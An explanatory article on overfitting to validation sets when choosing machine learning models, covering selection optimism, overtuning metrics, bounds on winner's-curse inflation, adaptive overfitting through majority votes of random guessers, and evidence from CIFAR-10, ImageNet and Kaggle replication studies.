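# Overfitting to the validation set when choosing models, and ensembles as a remedy

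## What a validation set is for, and how choosing by it misleads

A validation set is a set of examples that developers keep out of training and use to compare models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model fits a different set of examples, the training set. A score on the training set is a poor guide to quality, because a flexible enough model can memorise the answers. Developers must also make choices that training doesn't settle, such as what kind of model to use, how large to make it, how long to train it and how to prepare the data. They usually train several versions and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. Anything they compare this way is a candidate, whether it is a separate model, a saved stage of one training run or a particular combination of settings. Developers then measure the winning candidate on a third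 set of examples, the test set, which in principle they use only once.

What developers would like to know about a candidate is its true error, the error to expect on new data from the same source. If P is the probability distribution that generates pairs of an input x and a correct answer y, the true error of a model f is

true error(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

In classification, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the true error is the chance of a mistake on a new example. The chapter *Generalization* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that nobody can calculate this error exactly, because that would require the formula for P or an endless supply of examples. Developers therefore estimate it by the average loss on a finite sample of held-out data.

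This average is unbiased if the sample was not used to train or choose the model. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* describe it as sometimes too big and sometimes too small, but correct on average. The typical size of its error depends on the sample size. If a model is right with probability p, its accuracy measured on n independent examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, this is 4 percentage points on 100 examples and 0.4 points on 10,000.

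The measurement stays unbiased only as long as nobody uses it to choose a model. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, once an error estimate affects which model the developer chooses, the test set behind it has become a validation set. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, in his machine learning course at Caltech, grades the data by "contamination", meaning optimistic bias in the error estimate. The training set is totally contaminated, the validation set is slightly contaminated, and the test set is clean.

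File names don't reliably show whether data is used for validation or testing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) report in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that most papers both developed and tested their models on the official validation set of ImageNet, for years the standard benchmark for image recognition. Widely copied code still follows this practice. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, point to the official example for the software library PyTorch, which scores the model on ImageNet's validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. Several well-known research codebases also label this data "test" in their printed output. From here on, "validation set" and "test set" refer to how the data is used, whatever the files are called.

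### A hundred guessers

The effect of picking a winner is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose 100 people answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each can expect 50 right answers, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution as 5.015 standard deviations. By symmetry, as Cook notes elsewhere, the highest is expected to be half that distance above the mean, or about 2.51 standard deviations. Coin-tossing scores are close enough to normally distributed that the expected top score is about 50 + 5 × 2.51 ≈ 62.5, or 62 to 63 percent.

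On 100 new questions, the winner's expected score is 50 again. The validation gap is the chosen candidate's validation score minus its test score, whatever the cause of the difference. Here it averages about 12.5 points. All of it is selection optimism, the part of the gap caused by picking the highest scorer, because the marking was correct and the 100 scores together still average about 50.

Choosing by validation error can mislead even with only two candidates. The Georgia Tech slides consider two models with the same true error, each with an error estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The lower of the two estimates is too low 75 percent of the time, because it is too high only if both estimates are.

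### Three problems under one name

The winning coin-tosser's score is inflated, but choosing that person did no harm, since everyone else was equally bad. A choice can even be right when the winner's score is inflated. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) gives an example with two candidates. The first has a validation error of 30 percent and a true error of 40 percent; the second has a validation error of 20 percent and a true error of 35 percent. Choosing by validation error picks the second, which is the better model even though its validation error understates its true error by 15 points, compared with 10 for the first.

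Noise can also give a worse model the higher validation score. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 82 and 80 percent and are compared on a validation set of 100 examples. If their mistakes are independent, the weaker model scores higher roughly one time in three. This happens less often if the models tend to get the same examples wrong, because an unlucky sample then lowers both scores. During a search, the weaker model may therefore replace a better one that was already leading. A search that ends with a candidate whose true error is higher than that of an earlier leader has overtuned.

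Performance can also fall for reasons unrelated to how the model was chosen. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 5 percent of healthy patients and 30 percent of sick ones. Its expected error is 7.5 percent on a validation set where one patient in ten is sick, but 15 percent at a hospital where four in ten are sick. The increase comes entirely from the different mix of patients, since the model is the same and was not picked from several candidates. A difference between the populations that the validation and test data come from is called a distribution shift, and even an infinitely large validation set from the old population would not have revealed it.

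The literature often fails to distinguish these problems. *GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026) uses "validation overfitting" for any case in which a model does well on validation data but badly on test data, and counts both repeated selection and distribution shift among the causes. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) uses "overtuning" to mean an over-optimistic validation score. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) extends "overtuning" to settings chosen badly because the developer scored them on the training data. A reader therefore has to check which difference a "validation overfitting" figure measures.

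Recht and colleagues offer a cleaner way of taking a gap apart. Adapted to validation and test data, and with the signs arranged so that a positive number means a worse result on the test set, their decomposition reads

test error − validation error = (true error on the validation population − validation error) + (true error on the test population − true error on the validation population) + (test error − true error on the test population).

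The first bracket combines selection optimism with chance variation in the validation sample. The second is the effect of distribution shift, and the third is chance variation in the test sample, which averages to zero if the test set played no part in the choice. Because the true errors are unknown, we can't tell from one model's two scores how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from shift. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models at once. Overtuning does not appear in the equation because it concerns a comparison between candidates, and the equation describes only one.

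### The definitions, and one search worked through

Schneider and colleagues wrote their definitions for hyperparameter optimisation, the search for good values of the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update. The definitions fit any search that tries candidates one after another. Let c₁, c₂, …, cₜ be the candidates tried so far, and let the leader, Lₜ, be the one with the lowest validation error. Let val(c) be a candidate's validation error and test(c) its true error, which researchers estimate on a separate test set. All the data come from one population.

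Overtuning(t) = test(Lₜ) − min{test(L₁), …, test(Lₜ)}

This is how much worse the present leader truly is than the best leader so far. It cannot be negative.

Relative overtuning(t) = overtuning(t) ÷ [test(L₁) − min{test(L₁), …, test(Lₜ)}]

The divisor is the largest true improvement over the starting point that any leader achieved. A value of 0.1 means the search has lost a tenth of that improvement, and a value of 1 means it has lost all of it. Above 1, the developer would have done better to keep the first candidate.

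Meta-overfitting(t) = test(Lₜ) − val(Lₜ)

This is the validation gap, expressed in error.

Test regret(t) = test(Lₜ) − min{test(c₁), …, test(cₜ)}

Here the comparison includes every candidate tried, even those that never led. Schneider and colleagues also define an "oracle" version that compares the leader with the best candidate in the entire search space, but it is generally impractical to compute.

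The table illustrates this with an invented search of five candidates, four of which take the lead in turn. Errors are in percent, and the four columns on the right describe the leader after each step.

| Candidate tried | Validation error | True error | Leader | Overtuning | Relative overtuning | Meta-overfitting | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | A | 0 | undefined | 2 | 0 |
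| B | 17 | 18 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 18 | 16 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 15 | 19 | D | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 14 | 20 | E | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |

The leader's validation error falls steadily from 20 to 17, 15 and 14, but its true error falls from 22 to 18 and then rises to 20. The search ends with 2 points of overtuning, losing half of the 4 points it had gained by the time it reached B. A developer who published E's validation error as an estimate of future performance would be 6 points too optimistic. The best of the five models was C, which never led because its validation score was unlucky. Stopping after C would have avoided the overtuning but would still have selected B, with a regret of 2 points.

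The example also shows why Schneider and colleagues give the gap less weight than overtuning. A search uses validation errors only to rank candidates. If every candidate's validation error were exactly 5 points too low, the ranking would still be correct and overtuning would be impossible, even though the published error would be misleading. Overtuning does, however, require a gap for at least one of the earlier and later leaders. If validation error equalled true error for both, the later one could not have taken the lead while being truly worse.

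Low overtuning is not a goal in itself. Schneider and colleagues imagine one developer who tries a single configuration, with a true error of 35 percent, and another who tries ten and ends with one at 22 percent after passing over an earlier leader at 20 percent. Only the second developer has overtuned, but that developer has a much better model. Relative overtuning can mislead when the search had little to gain, because a trivial loss divided by a trivial improvement can give a large ratio. When Schneider and colleagues applied the measure to published searches, they left out those with almost no true improvement. About 40 percent of the rest showed some overtuning, most of it mild.

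### What uses up a validation set

A validation set loses independence from the candidate models only when somebody bases a decision on it, and it loses a little more with each decision. Tuning hyperparameters is an obvious example, but many of these decisions hardly feel like choosing a model. Early stopping, which means halting a training run when the validation error no longer improves, is a choice among all the moments at which the run could have ended. Keeping the best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, is much the same choice made afterwards. Pintelas and Livieris count N × q comparisons for N training runs with q checks each. Twenty runs with fifty checks each therefore give a thousand chances of a lucky score, although neighbouring checkpoints are far too similar for those chances to be independent.

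Researchers can even select among random seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's arbitrary starting values. Fregonara and colleagues cite the language model BERT, whose developers restarted training several times on some smaller tasks and kept the run that did best on the development set, another name for the validation set.

Choosing features, the input variables a model may use, can also overfit the validation set. Schröder and colleagues recall Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst takes variables made of pure noise, keeps those that happen to correlate with the outcome, and obtains a regression that looks statistically significant. Choosing how to prepare the data, such as how to fill in missing values or rescale measurements, carries the same risk whenever the developer chooses by validation score.

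In all of these cases the developer could have listed the candidates beforehand. Often, though, what to try next depends on the results so far, which makes the search adaptive. A person might look at the latest scores and change the plan; Bayesian optimisation does this automatically, by fitting a statistical model to past results and proposing settings that look promising. Schröder and colleagues distinguish the overfitting that comes from picking the best of many candidates from a further, adaptive kind, in which the candidates themselves become increasingly tailored to one validation set.

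Practitioners can also use the validation set to build an ensemble, which is a predictor that combines the outputs of several models, for instance by averaging their predicted probabilities or taking a majority vote. Its members may be different kinds of model, or the same kind trained with different settings, data or random seeds.

An ensemble can help because its members' mistakes can cancel out. If three classifiers are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. Real models share many of their mistakes, so they gain less. An ensemble also keeps the developer from relying on one model whose lead may be luck. A vote among all 100 coin-tossers would be right half the time on new questions, and its expected score on the original questions would also be 50 percent, because nobody was picked for scoring well. This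 protection weakens when the developer chooses members by their validation scores. Greedy ensemble selection, a common method, does this at every step by adding whichever model most improves the ensemble's validation score.

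## Calculating how much the winner's score is inflated

For the coin-tossers, the best of 100 scores was expected to lie about 2.51 standard deviations above the average. The same calculation works for real classifiers, using the standard deviation of a single score, called its standard error. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, measured on 1,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. If 100 such models make independent mistakes, the best of them should score about 2.51 × 0.95 ≈ 2.4 points above 90. The developer would then see a score of about 92.4 percent for a model whose true accuracy is 90 percent.

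Treating the scores as normally distributed is reasonable here because, for a fixed list of models, the errors in the scores approach a joint normal distribution as the validation set grows (Guan, 2018, *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*). The highest score is biased upwards because the maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum of several estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expectations (*Valuing Winners*, 2026).

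### A bound on the best of M scores

A simple formula limits the inflation for any number of candidates M. Let X₁, …, X_M be the errors in the scores, meaning measured accuracy minus true accuracy. If all candidates are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest X, and the expected inflation is E[max X]. For any positive number θ,

max X ≤ (1/θ) ln(e^(θX₁) + … + e^(θX_M)),

because the sum is at least as large as its largest term. Now take expectations on both sides. The logarithm is concave, so moving the expectation inside it can only make the right-hand side larger. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ has E[e^(θX)] = e^(θ²σ²/2), which gives

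E[max X] ≤ (1/θ) ln(M e^(θ²σ²/2)) = (ln M)/θ + θσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at θ = √(2 ln M)/σ, where it becomes

E[max X] ≤ σ√(2 ln M).

For 100 candidates, √(2 ln 100) is 3.03, so the bound in the example is 3.03 × 0.95 ≈ 2.9 points, compared with an expected value of 2.4 points.

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove a bound of this form for models scored on one shared validation set. The validation examples must be independent draws from one population. A thousand scans from fifty patients do not count as a thousand examples. The errors must also be sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution of the stated width. Accuracies of 50 percent or more meet this condition exactly on the upper side, the only side that matters here, but an unbounded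 loss such as squared error may not. Finally, the candidates must be fixed before anyone looks at their validation scores.

The candidates' errors need not be independent. De la Pena and colleagues state a version with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix in place of σ². That eigenvalue grows as the errors become more alike, so their version gets looser when candidates share errors. Their proof also works with the largest single variance, which gives the formula above.

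The bound √(2 ln M) is a poor estimate when there are few candidates. For four candidates it is 1.67, while the true expected maximum is 1.03 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). The table compares the two and converts the expected maximum into points of accuracy, for equally good candidates with 90 percent accuracy and independent errors.

| Candidates | Expected maximum (standard errors) | Bound (standard errors) | Inflation on 200 examples | Inflation on 1,000 examples | Inflation on 10,000 examples |
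|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

The standard error is 2.12 points on 200 examples and 0.30 on 10,000, so the bounds for 100 candidates are 6.4 and 0.9 points. The normal approximation slightly overestimates the inflation when the validation set is small, because the score of a model with 90 percent accuracy can rise by at most 10 points but can fall much further. For 100 candidates, an exact binomial calculation gives 4.9 points on 200 examples, where the approximation gives 5.3, and 2.3 instead of 2.4 on 1,000. For 10,000 candidates on 200 examples, it gives 7.1 instead of 8.2.

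The number of candidates affects the inflation much less than the number of validation examples does. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the inflation by about half. The inflation falls with the square root of the number of examples, so going from 200 examples to 10,000 divides it by about seven, and halving it takes four times as many examples.

The formula also shows why the best scores of two methods are hard to compare when one method had more settings to try. Guan imagines method A, with one tuning parameter and a best validation error of 10 percent, and method B, with five parameters and a best validation error of 6 percent. B may not be better. Suppose the developer tries six values of each parameter, which gives 6 candidates for A and 7,776 for B, all of them truly 90 percent accurate. On 200 examples with independent errors, the expected inflation is about 2.6 points for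 A and 7.0 for B, so B would score more than 4 points higher just because it had more candidates. Neighbouring settings share most of their mistakes, so the actual difference in inflation would be smaller.

These figures are averages, and a developer may prefer a guarantee. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard one. For M classifiers fixed in advance, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2M·e^(−2ε²n). With 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, all the scores are within 6.4 points of the truth with 95 percent probability. This margin is much wider than the 2.4-point average because it covers errors in both directions, for every candidate at once and at any level of accuracy. Abu-Mostafa derives a bound of the same order, √(ln M/n), by treating the choice among finalists as a small round of training on the validation set.

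### Candidates that make the same mistakes

Candidates in one search usually resemble each other. They have the same training data and often the same architecture, so a hard validation example tends to defeat many of them together. Suppose the errors of any two scores have the same correlation ρ. We can then write each error as a shared part plus an individual part,

Xᵢ = σ(√ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ),

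where S and all the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the same construction for equally correlated populations. The shared part raises or lowers every score by the same amount. It cannot affect who wins, and it averages zero. Only the individual parts compete, so the expected inflation is

σ√(1 − ρ) × (expected maximum of M independent standard normals).

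In the example with 1,000 validation examples, the inflation of 2.4 points falls to 1.7 at ρ = 0.5, to 1.2 at ρ = 0.75 and to 0.75 at ρ = 0.9. The luck that the models share still affects the winner's score, but as ordinary sampling error, which can raise or lower it.

A developer can estimate the individual part by counting disagreements. For two equally accurate candidates, let q be the share of validation examples that exactly one of them gets right. Then σ²(1 − ρ) equals q/(2n). If two models at 90 percent accuracy disagree on 4.5 percent of 1,000 examples, the individual noise is √(0.045/2,000) ≈ 0.47 points, which corresponds to ρ = 0.75. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 18 percent. The next section uses studies of shared benchmarks to examine how similar models are in practice.

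The same reasoning explains why Blum and Hardt recommend a paired test for comparing two competition submissions. The test uses the difference between the two submissions on each example, so the luck they share cancels out.

### When some candidates really are better

So far we have assumed that all candidates are equally good, which is the worst case for inflation. The bound still holds when they differ, because the winner's score can't exceed its true accuracy by more than the largest error among all the scores, and the bound already covers that error. De la Pena and colleagues also prove that real differences in quality can only reduce the expected amount by which the top score exceeds the best candidate's true accuracy.

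This amount differs from the winner's own inflation. *Valuing Winners* lists both among the definitions of the "winner's curse", the common name for the disappointment that follows when somebody picks the highest of several noisy estimates. They are linked by

winner's score − winner's true accuracy = (winner's score − best true accuracy) + (best true accuracy − winner's true accuracy).

The last bracket is the test regret defined earlier, and correcting the winner's score afterwards does not change it.

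A normal model shows how much of the winner's lead is real. Let the candidates' true accuracies vary around their average with standard deviation s, and let each score have individual noise with standard deviation e. The measured scores then have a spread of √(s² + e²). Hu and Tang prove that, in expectation, a fraction

h² = s²/(s² + e²)

of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real, and the rest is luck. The breeder's equation in genetics has the same form: it predicts how much of the parents' superiority their offspring will inherit. The next table applies the split to 100 candidates that average 90 percent, with 1,000 examples and independent errors, so that e = 0.95. All figures are in points.

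| Spread of true accuracy (s) | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real part | Luck | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

As the candidates differ more in true performance, luck makes up less of the winner's lead and choosing between them becomes more valuable. Correlation between the candidates' errors has the same effect, because it shrinks e without changing s. With s = 0.5, a correlation of ρ = 0.75 raises the real part of the lead from 0.6 to 0.9 points and lowers the part due to luck from 2.1 to 0.8.

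In this model it pays to keep searching. If s = 1 and the number of candidates grows from 100 to 10,000, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate rises from 1.8 to 2.8 points, while the luck in its score rises from 1.6 to 2.5. The developer gets a better model and a less believable score. Any particular change of leader may still be a mistake, but on average a higher scorer is the better bet. The reason is that all candidates come from the same population and have equally noisy scores, so the best estimate of a candidate's true accuracy,

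average + h² × (score − average),

always rises with the score.

### When a longer search makes the choice worse

That argument fails when scores differ in reliability. In the s = 1 case, h² is 0.53 for a score based on 1,000 examples, so a leading model that scored 92 on that many has an expected true accuracy of 90 + 0.53 × 2 ≈ 91.1. Suppose a new model from the same population scores 93, but on only 200 examples. Its score is noisier, so h² is only 0.18 and its expected true accuracy is 90 + 0.18 × 3 ≈ 90.5. Switching to the new model therefore lowers true accuracy by about half a point on average. Developers risk this mistake when they rank quick partial evaluations alongside full ones.

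It also breaks down when later candidates are weaker than earlier ones. Suppose the best ideas have already been tried, and new candidates average 88 percent instead of 90, with the same spread as before and scores as reliable as the leader's. A new candidate that scores 92.5 has an expected true accuracy of only 88 + 0.53 × 4.5 ≈ 90.4, which is lower than that of the leader, which scored 92. The new candidate would need a score of about 93.8 to match the leader's expected accuracy. About two in a thousand new candidates would score 92 or more, and a developer who always keeps the highest score will accept them, so the search tends towards overtuning.

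Hu and Tang also work out a starker case, in which a single proposed change makes a model worse by exactly one standard error of the measured difference. If the developer tests the change on fresh data and adopts it when it looks better, they will adopt it 16 percent of the time. In those cases the noise averages 1.53 standard errors, so the developer records an average gain of about half a standard error even though the model has become one standard error worse.

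Most late candidates in Hu and Tang's experiments were weak. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own task instructions. Each round produced four proposals, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small validation set. They also scored every proposal on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of proposals improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average proposal lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 13.5 points.

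Those runs also test the normal model. For instructions adopted in the first round, before any reuse of the selection set, the model predicted that measured gains would exceed real ones by 9.0 points with 16 selection items, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256. The observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. The agreement holds only on average, and predictions for single tasks missed by several points. In a separate check on proposals scored for this purpose, the model tended to overestimate how much of a lead was real when a few proposals were disastrous. Such failures widen the spread of true accuracy without helping to tell the good proposals apart.

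By the end of the runs in the main study, the selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. By the square-root rule, sixteen times as much data should divide the inflation by four, to roughly 3 to 5 points, so the rule is fairly accurate even here.

Reusing the same items may also keep out harmful candidates, because a candidate that leads by luck keeps its inflated score and newcomers must beat that score to replace it. This possible effect, which Hu and Tang call "lock-in", could also keep out some better candidates. Their data fit this explanation, but they did not isolate the mechanism.

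### How a vote of random guessers reaches 57 percent

All the bounds above assume that the candidates were fixed before anyone saw a validation score. In an adaptive search, the inflation can be far larger. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook, show this with a recipe they call "overfitting by ensembling", for questions with two possible answers:

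1. Draw k classifiers that guess at random.
2. Score them on the validation set and keep those that are right more than half the time.
3. Combine the ones kept by majority vote.

With n = 10,000 validation examples and k = 1,000 guessers, each guesser's score has a standard error of 0.5 points around 50 percent. About 500 guessers score above 50 percent, and these average 50.4 percent, because the mean of the upper half of a normal distribution is 0.8 standard deviations above the centre. Each of these guessers therefore has a probability of about 0.504 of being right on any one validation example. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the guessers' votes on an example are still independent once the scores are known. We can therefore expect 252 of the 500 votes to be right, with a standard deviation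 of about 11. The correct answer needs more than 250 votes for a majority, and the expected margin of 2 votes is 0.18 standard deviations, so it wins a majority about 57 percent of the time.

The best single guesser out of 1,000 scores about 50 + 3.24 × 0.5 ≈ 51.6 percent. On new questions, both that guesser and the vote are right half the time. When k is small compared with n, the vote's apparent advantage is about 0.22 × √(k/n), while the best single guesser's grows only like √((ln k)/n). The table shows how quickly the gap grows with k on 10,000 examples.

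| Random guessers | Best single guesser, validation accuracy | Majority vote of those kept, validation accuracy | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt, who published the construction earlier as an attack on competition leaderboards, simulated it with 12,000 random labels. The leaderboard used 4,000 of these to score submissions. The vote's accuracy rose steadily on those 4,000 and stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

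When the bound is applied to the vote, M must include every vote the procedure could have produced, because the validation scores determined which guessers were kept. With 1,000 decisions to keep or drop, M is 2^1,000 and the bound is 0.5 × √(2 × 1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 18.6 points. The 7 points observed are well below that. Counting the vote as just the 1,001st candidate would give a bound of σ√(2 ln 1,001) ≈ 1.9 points, which the vote would appear to break.

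Hardt and Recht use the same idea to bound the inflation from any adaptive search. They draw a tree in which every possible score leads to a different next candidate. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so after k steps the tree has at most about (n + 1)^k candidates, and the inflation is at most of order √(k ln(n + 1)/n). An adaptive search therefore can't inflate the score much more than this simple vote does. Methods that reveal less about each score work by reducing the number of branches in the tree.

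Very little adaptivity is enough to inflate the score. Feldman and colleagues point out that the guessers are independent of each other and that only the final step uses the scores. The inflation is smaller when there are more classes, because random guesses then carry less information about the right one. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to match the inflation of a two-class problem grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Feldman and colleagues also attacked the 50,000-image ImageNet benchmark, which has 1,000 classes, with the help of an ordinary trained model. Their best attack gained about 3 percentage points of spurious accuracy from 5,000 queries.

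An analyst can make the same mistake when choosing input variables. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the analyst measures how strongly each variable correlates with the label on the held-out data, and later scores the finished classifier on the same data. Cross-validation would not help if the analyst used the same examples both to check the variables and to score the classifier built from them.

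In the guessing example, combining models is how the overfitting happens. The vote among all the coin-tossers gained nothing, but this vote includes only the lucky half. Selecting them raises the average member's score by only 0.4 points, and the vote amplifies this to 7 points, just as it would amplify a small amount of real skill. Feldman and colleagues note that the best version of the attack, which gives more weight to higher-scoring guessers, uses essentially the same rule as AdaBoost, a well-known method for building strong classifiers out of weak ones. A developer who drops the models with poor validation scores and lets the rest vote follows the same steps. With real models, the vote amplifies skill as well as luck, though the effect is weaker because the models share many mistakes. The ensemble's score on those same validation examples cannot show how much of its advantage is skill.

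## What studies of shared benchmarks have found

By 2018, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two datasets for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers published their scores and built on each other's best models, so the field was in effect running a single adaptive search. The vote of random guessers shows that such a search can, in principle, produce large gains by luck alone.

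### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues looked for such gains by building new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 in 2018 and 10,000 images for ImageNet in 2019. They took the images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original labelling instructions. They then ran models from about a decade of research on both the old and the new test sets. Every model did worse on the new ones, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance can't explain drops of that size, because an accuracy measured on 10,000 images is usually within 1 point of the model's true accuracy.

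That leaves selection and distribution shift. To tell them apart, Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its old accuracy and fitted a line. Suppose much of the field's progress had been luck on the old images. The later models, which had the most tuning behind them, would then have higher old scores without matching gains on the new images, and the line would rise by less than one point per point. The fitted lines were steeper than that:

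CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A point gained on the old images was therefore worth more than a point on the new ones.

A steep line is weaker evidence than it looks, because harder images can produce one without any help from selection. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. If the classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is

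accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Making all the images harder by the same amount lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) equally for every classifier. But a strong classifier loses fewer percentage points than a weak one, which makes the line steeper. The last column of the table applies the conversion to some of the published accuracies.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in Φ⁻¹(accuracy) |
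|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |
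| ImageNet: Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 0.32 |

On CIFAR-10, a single shift in difficulty accounts for drops of 2.9 to 12.5 points, and the best model shows no sign of extra inflation. But the check could miss half a point of inflation in that model's 98.4 percent, which would change its entry by about 0.11, roughly the margin of error from having only 2,000 new images. On ImageNet, the drop is slightly larger for the better models. Either about a point of extra inflation or a wider spread of difficulty among the new images could cause that.

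Recht and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their argument. If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the line would sit lower, and nobody could distinguish this from a shift. Their best evidence that shift caused most of the drop comes from the labelling. For ImageNet, they asked online workers which images showed a given class and recorded the share who selected each image. The main new test set matched the old one in this share. When they instead chose images that more workers had selected, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the most-selected images, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. All three new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

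The matching was biased because each share came from a small number of workers. Some ambiguous images matched the target by luck and were harder than their shares suggested. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again and corrected for this bias. Their correction left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, give or take 1.5. That remainder includes any effect of choosing models by their scores on the old images, along with the effects of any other differences between the two sets.

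The order of the models barely changed, except where the old scores were close. PNASNet fell from first place to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first. They had been 0.4 points apart on the old images, and both scored 72.2 percent on the new ones.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Competitions on Kaggle allow a cleaner test. Participants submit predictions for a set of unlabelled examples, which the site divides into a public part and a private part. It shows participants their score on the public part during the competition and ranks them by their score on the private part at the end. The public examples thus serve as a validation set and the private ones as a test set. There is normally no shift between them, because Kaggle usually divides the examples at random.

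Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, looking most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. The one with the most submissions had 35,247, which predicted voting outcomes and received public scores based on 249,344 examples. The bound σ√(2 ln M) limits the expected inflation to about half a point for that many candidates fixed in advance. A vote of the same number of random guessers could gain about 8 points on a two-class problem of that size. The competition's public and private scores were almost identical, even among the top tenth of submissions.

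Roelofs and colleagues also checked whether the differences between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce. For each submission, they held the total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often a random split into public and private parts would yield a difference at least as large. In most of the four biggest competitions, large differences were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as one would expect from selection. But submissions in one competition share a single split and resemble each other, so their differences are not independent evidence. The effect was also small. The top submissions' public and private scores differed visibly in two of the four competitions, by about 1 point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

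Averaged over all submissions, public accuracy was within about 2 points of private accuracy in all but five of the 34 competitions. The largest difference came from a contest on robot surface detection, whose organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. Three others had a very small public or private set, with 90 public examples in one and 209 and 100 private examples in the other two. At 80 percent accuracy, a score on 90 examples has a standard error of 4.2 points. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

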